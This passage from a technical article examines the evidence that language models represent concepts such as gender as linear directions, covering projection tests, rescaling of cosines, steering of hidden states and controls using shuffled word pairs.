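These parallelograms were all measured in GloVe, not in the language models that gave the answers. When Liu and colleagues measured the same offsets in the hidden states of four of the models, the link with ratings was much weaker. The standardised coefficient was 0.193 for GloVe, 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B, and about 0.04 or less for the other three. They conclude that models can produce answers that fit a parallelogram without storing one. But they used raw hidden states, which Feucht and colleagues found work much worse for this arithmetic than filtered ones, so the low coefficients may understate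 what the models contain.

### Testing a direction without a nearest-word search

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) dropped the search. They tested the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, using 27 concepts drawn mostly from BATS. They ran the test on the unembedding vectors of Llama-2-7B, which has one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of its 32,000 tokens.

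For the male-female concept, Park and colleagues had 11 pairs of words that are each a single token. They could not use *princess* because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". They set aside one pair at a time, such as *king* and *queen*, and averaged the differences of the other ten pairs to estimate a direction. They then projected queen − king onto that direction to measure how far the step from *king* to *queen* goes along it. For comparison, they projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs onto the estimated direction.

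In 26 of the 27 concepts, the true pairs went much further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was the relation between things and their parts, such as *bus* and *seats*.

This test avoids several of the artifacts in the king demonstration. It doesn't look for the nearest word, so it doesn't need to exclude the source words. Closeness between two words doesn't raise their score either, because a short difference can only have a short projection. The test also compares each pair with an average that leaves that pair out. Including the pair would produce a mean cosine of 0.30 even if the 11 offsets were unrelated.

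However, the projections do not show how parallel the offsets are, because a long offset can have a large projection onto the gender direction and still point mostly in other directions.

### What random pairs leave uncontrolled

Random pairs are a weak comparison because their words come from anywhere in the vocabulary, so their offsets have no common direction. The offsets of shuffled pairs can have a common direction, and for world knowledge in word2vec, Fournier and colleagues found them almost as parallel as the offsets of the true pairs. If they had used random pairs instead, they would have attributed all of that parallelism to the relation.

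The projection test gives nearly the same average for true and shuffled pairs, because the average offset is the same however the words are paired. If the direction were computed from every pair, the two averages would be identical. Leaving one pair out makes the result depend slightly on the pairing, but this effect shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

The relation between things and their colours shows how easy the test can be to pass. In pairs such as *ant* and *black*, the second word is always one of a few colour words, so replacing the things with random words would probably still produce a strong common direction, as it did for world knowledge in word2vec. The parts of things, such as *seats*, form no obvious group, which may be why the relation between things and their parts was the only one that failed.

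For gender, the problem is less serious if the claim is only that masculine and feminine words are separated along one direction, since wrongly matched pairs also go from male to female. But the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how common the words are. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) likewise notes that a single pair of words can represent several concepts at once. It adds that the method needs single-token pairs, which don't exist for concepts such as truthfulness.

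### Cosines depend on a choice of scale

Park and colleagues also question whether ordinary cosines between a model's unembedding vectors are meaningful. Suppose we multiply the first number in every unembedding vector by ten and divide the first number in every final hidden state by ten. All the dot products between hidden states and unembedding vectors stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the angles between the unembedding vectors change, and the nearest word to king − man + woman may change too. The same rescaling is possible in skip-gram, because its objective depends only on dot products between input and output vectors.

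Any such change would keep exactly parallel offsets parallel, but it would alter the angle between offsets that are 60 degrees apart. The ambiguity therefore affects the loosely parallel offsets that researchers find, but would not affect the perfect parallelogram of the original claim.

Their solution is to choose a scale on which unrelated concepts are perpendicular. Gender and language, for instance, can vary independently, as in *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. Under some assumptions, this leads to a new product of two vectors,

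⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a table of how their numbers vary together. Its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot. One benefit is that the difference between common and rare words, which overlapped with many other concepts under the ordinary product, overlaps much less with them under the new one. In the small model Gemma-2B, the ordinary product failed to reflect meaning while the new one still worked.

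Later work has weakened the evidence that Park and colleagues offered for this choice. Most of their concepts were nearly perpendicular, but so are most pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.016. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular, and that the rescaling produces the same result for concepts that cannot vary independently. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the pattern practically everywhere, "even at places they should not". These findings don't affect the projection test, where the true pairs differ from random ones.

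*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. For example, if each coordinate is rescaled by a different amount, the vectors before and after count as equivalent for a claim about exact parallelism, but not for one about cosines.

### Adding the direction to the model's state

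Park and colleagues next used the direction to change what the model predicts. They wrote 15 openings with the help of ChatGPT, such as "Long live the", and kept only those for which *king* was the most likely next word. They then added the gender direction to the final hidden state, after converting it with C⁻¹, and increased its strength α in steps. These were the most likely next tokens for three of the openings:

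| Strength α | "Long live the" | "The prince matured and eventually became the" | "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | king | king |
| 0.1 | Queen | king | king |
| 0.2 | queen | em | her |
| 0.3 | queen | queen | woman |
| 0.4 | queen | queen | woman |

The token "em" begins words such as *emperor*. In the third opening, *queen* rises to second place but *woman* overtakes it, so the added femininity outweighs the royal context.

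This test is unrestricted because *king* remains a possible answer throughout, and *queen* passes it in the first two openings. But the strength is adjustable, whereas king − man + woman adds the offset exactly once. The worked example with word2vec showed that adding the offset one and a half times can be enough to put *queen* ahead of *king*.

*Queen*'s gain on *king* is also less independent of the projection test than it looks. From the formula for the next token,

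log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If g is the gender direction, adding αC⁻¹g to λ increases this by

α gᵀC⁻¹(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α⟨g, γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩.

The last factor is the projection of queen − king onto the gender direction g. This is the same quantity as in the earlier test, except that the pairs used to compute g may now include king-queen itself. If the projection is positive, the intervention must raise *queen* relative to *king*, by the same amount in every opening. Park and colleagues also found that the intervention barely changed the balance between *king* and *King*. By the same algebra, the difference in capitalisation is nearly perpendicular to the gender direction, as a random direction would also be.

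The algebra does not guarantee that *queen* scores higher than the other 32,000 or so tokens, and the table shows that whether it does depends on the opening. The experiment changes the last hidden state, just before the model outputs a word, so it shows that the direction can control the output, but not that earlier layers use it to work out whether a ruler is male or female. Lee and colleagues make a related point about the theory, which applies only to the last layer.

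### Follow-ups with wrong pairs

The follow-up from Park's group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. It estimates vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Other recent studies add the control that the projection test lacks, though for relations other than gender.

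*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits linear maps that lead from a concept to its parent category. As a control, it gives every test concept a wrong parent from the same relation and scores the maps again:

| Model | True parents | Shuffled parents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 1.6% |

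The maps therefore find the parent of a particular concept, not just some word from the group of parents. The high accuracy on true parents is stronger evidence of this than the drop with shuffled labels. Much of that drop is automatic because a correct answer cannot also match a wrong label, so an accuracy of 84% limits the shuffled score to 16%. Success here does not imply parallel offsets, since a linear map can move different words in different directions instead of adding one fixed offset to all of them.

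Results are mixed for text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into single vectors for uses such as search. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applies ICA to the differences between paired texts, then repeats the analysis with the pairs shuffled. Correct pairing appears to matter on most of the data it discusses, since shuffling affected the best models most and left all models with similar values. The study also used the contradicting pairs from RTE3, a collection of texts paired with statements that they support or contradict. On these pairs, the signal did not depend on which text went with which statement, and a general separation between the two sets of texts was enough to produce it.

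Older work on sentences kept the exclusion rule. In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) turned word analogies into sentence analogies by inserting the words into templates, as in "I'm not sure if they can travel to Havana" and the same sentence with *Cuba*. They did not allow any of the three input sentences as the answer. Paired sentences like these differ by only one word, so the answer may be very close to the source sentence before any vector arithmetic.

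For two other relations, entailment and negation, they used a stricter design. The program had to choose between the right sentence and altered copies of it, with words deleted, masked or rearranged, or with *not* added or removed. Being close to the source sentence then helps less, because the wrong answers are close to it too.

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* compares the offset method with several baselines, using single-word vectors from both older and newer models. The baselines include a nearest-neighbour method, one that accepts similarity to any of the three input words, and one that compares the two word pairs directly.

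Whether a large language model represents a relation as a direction may depend on its training text, much as it did for word2vec. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues of GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The study found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but none for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives.
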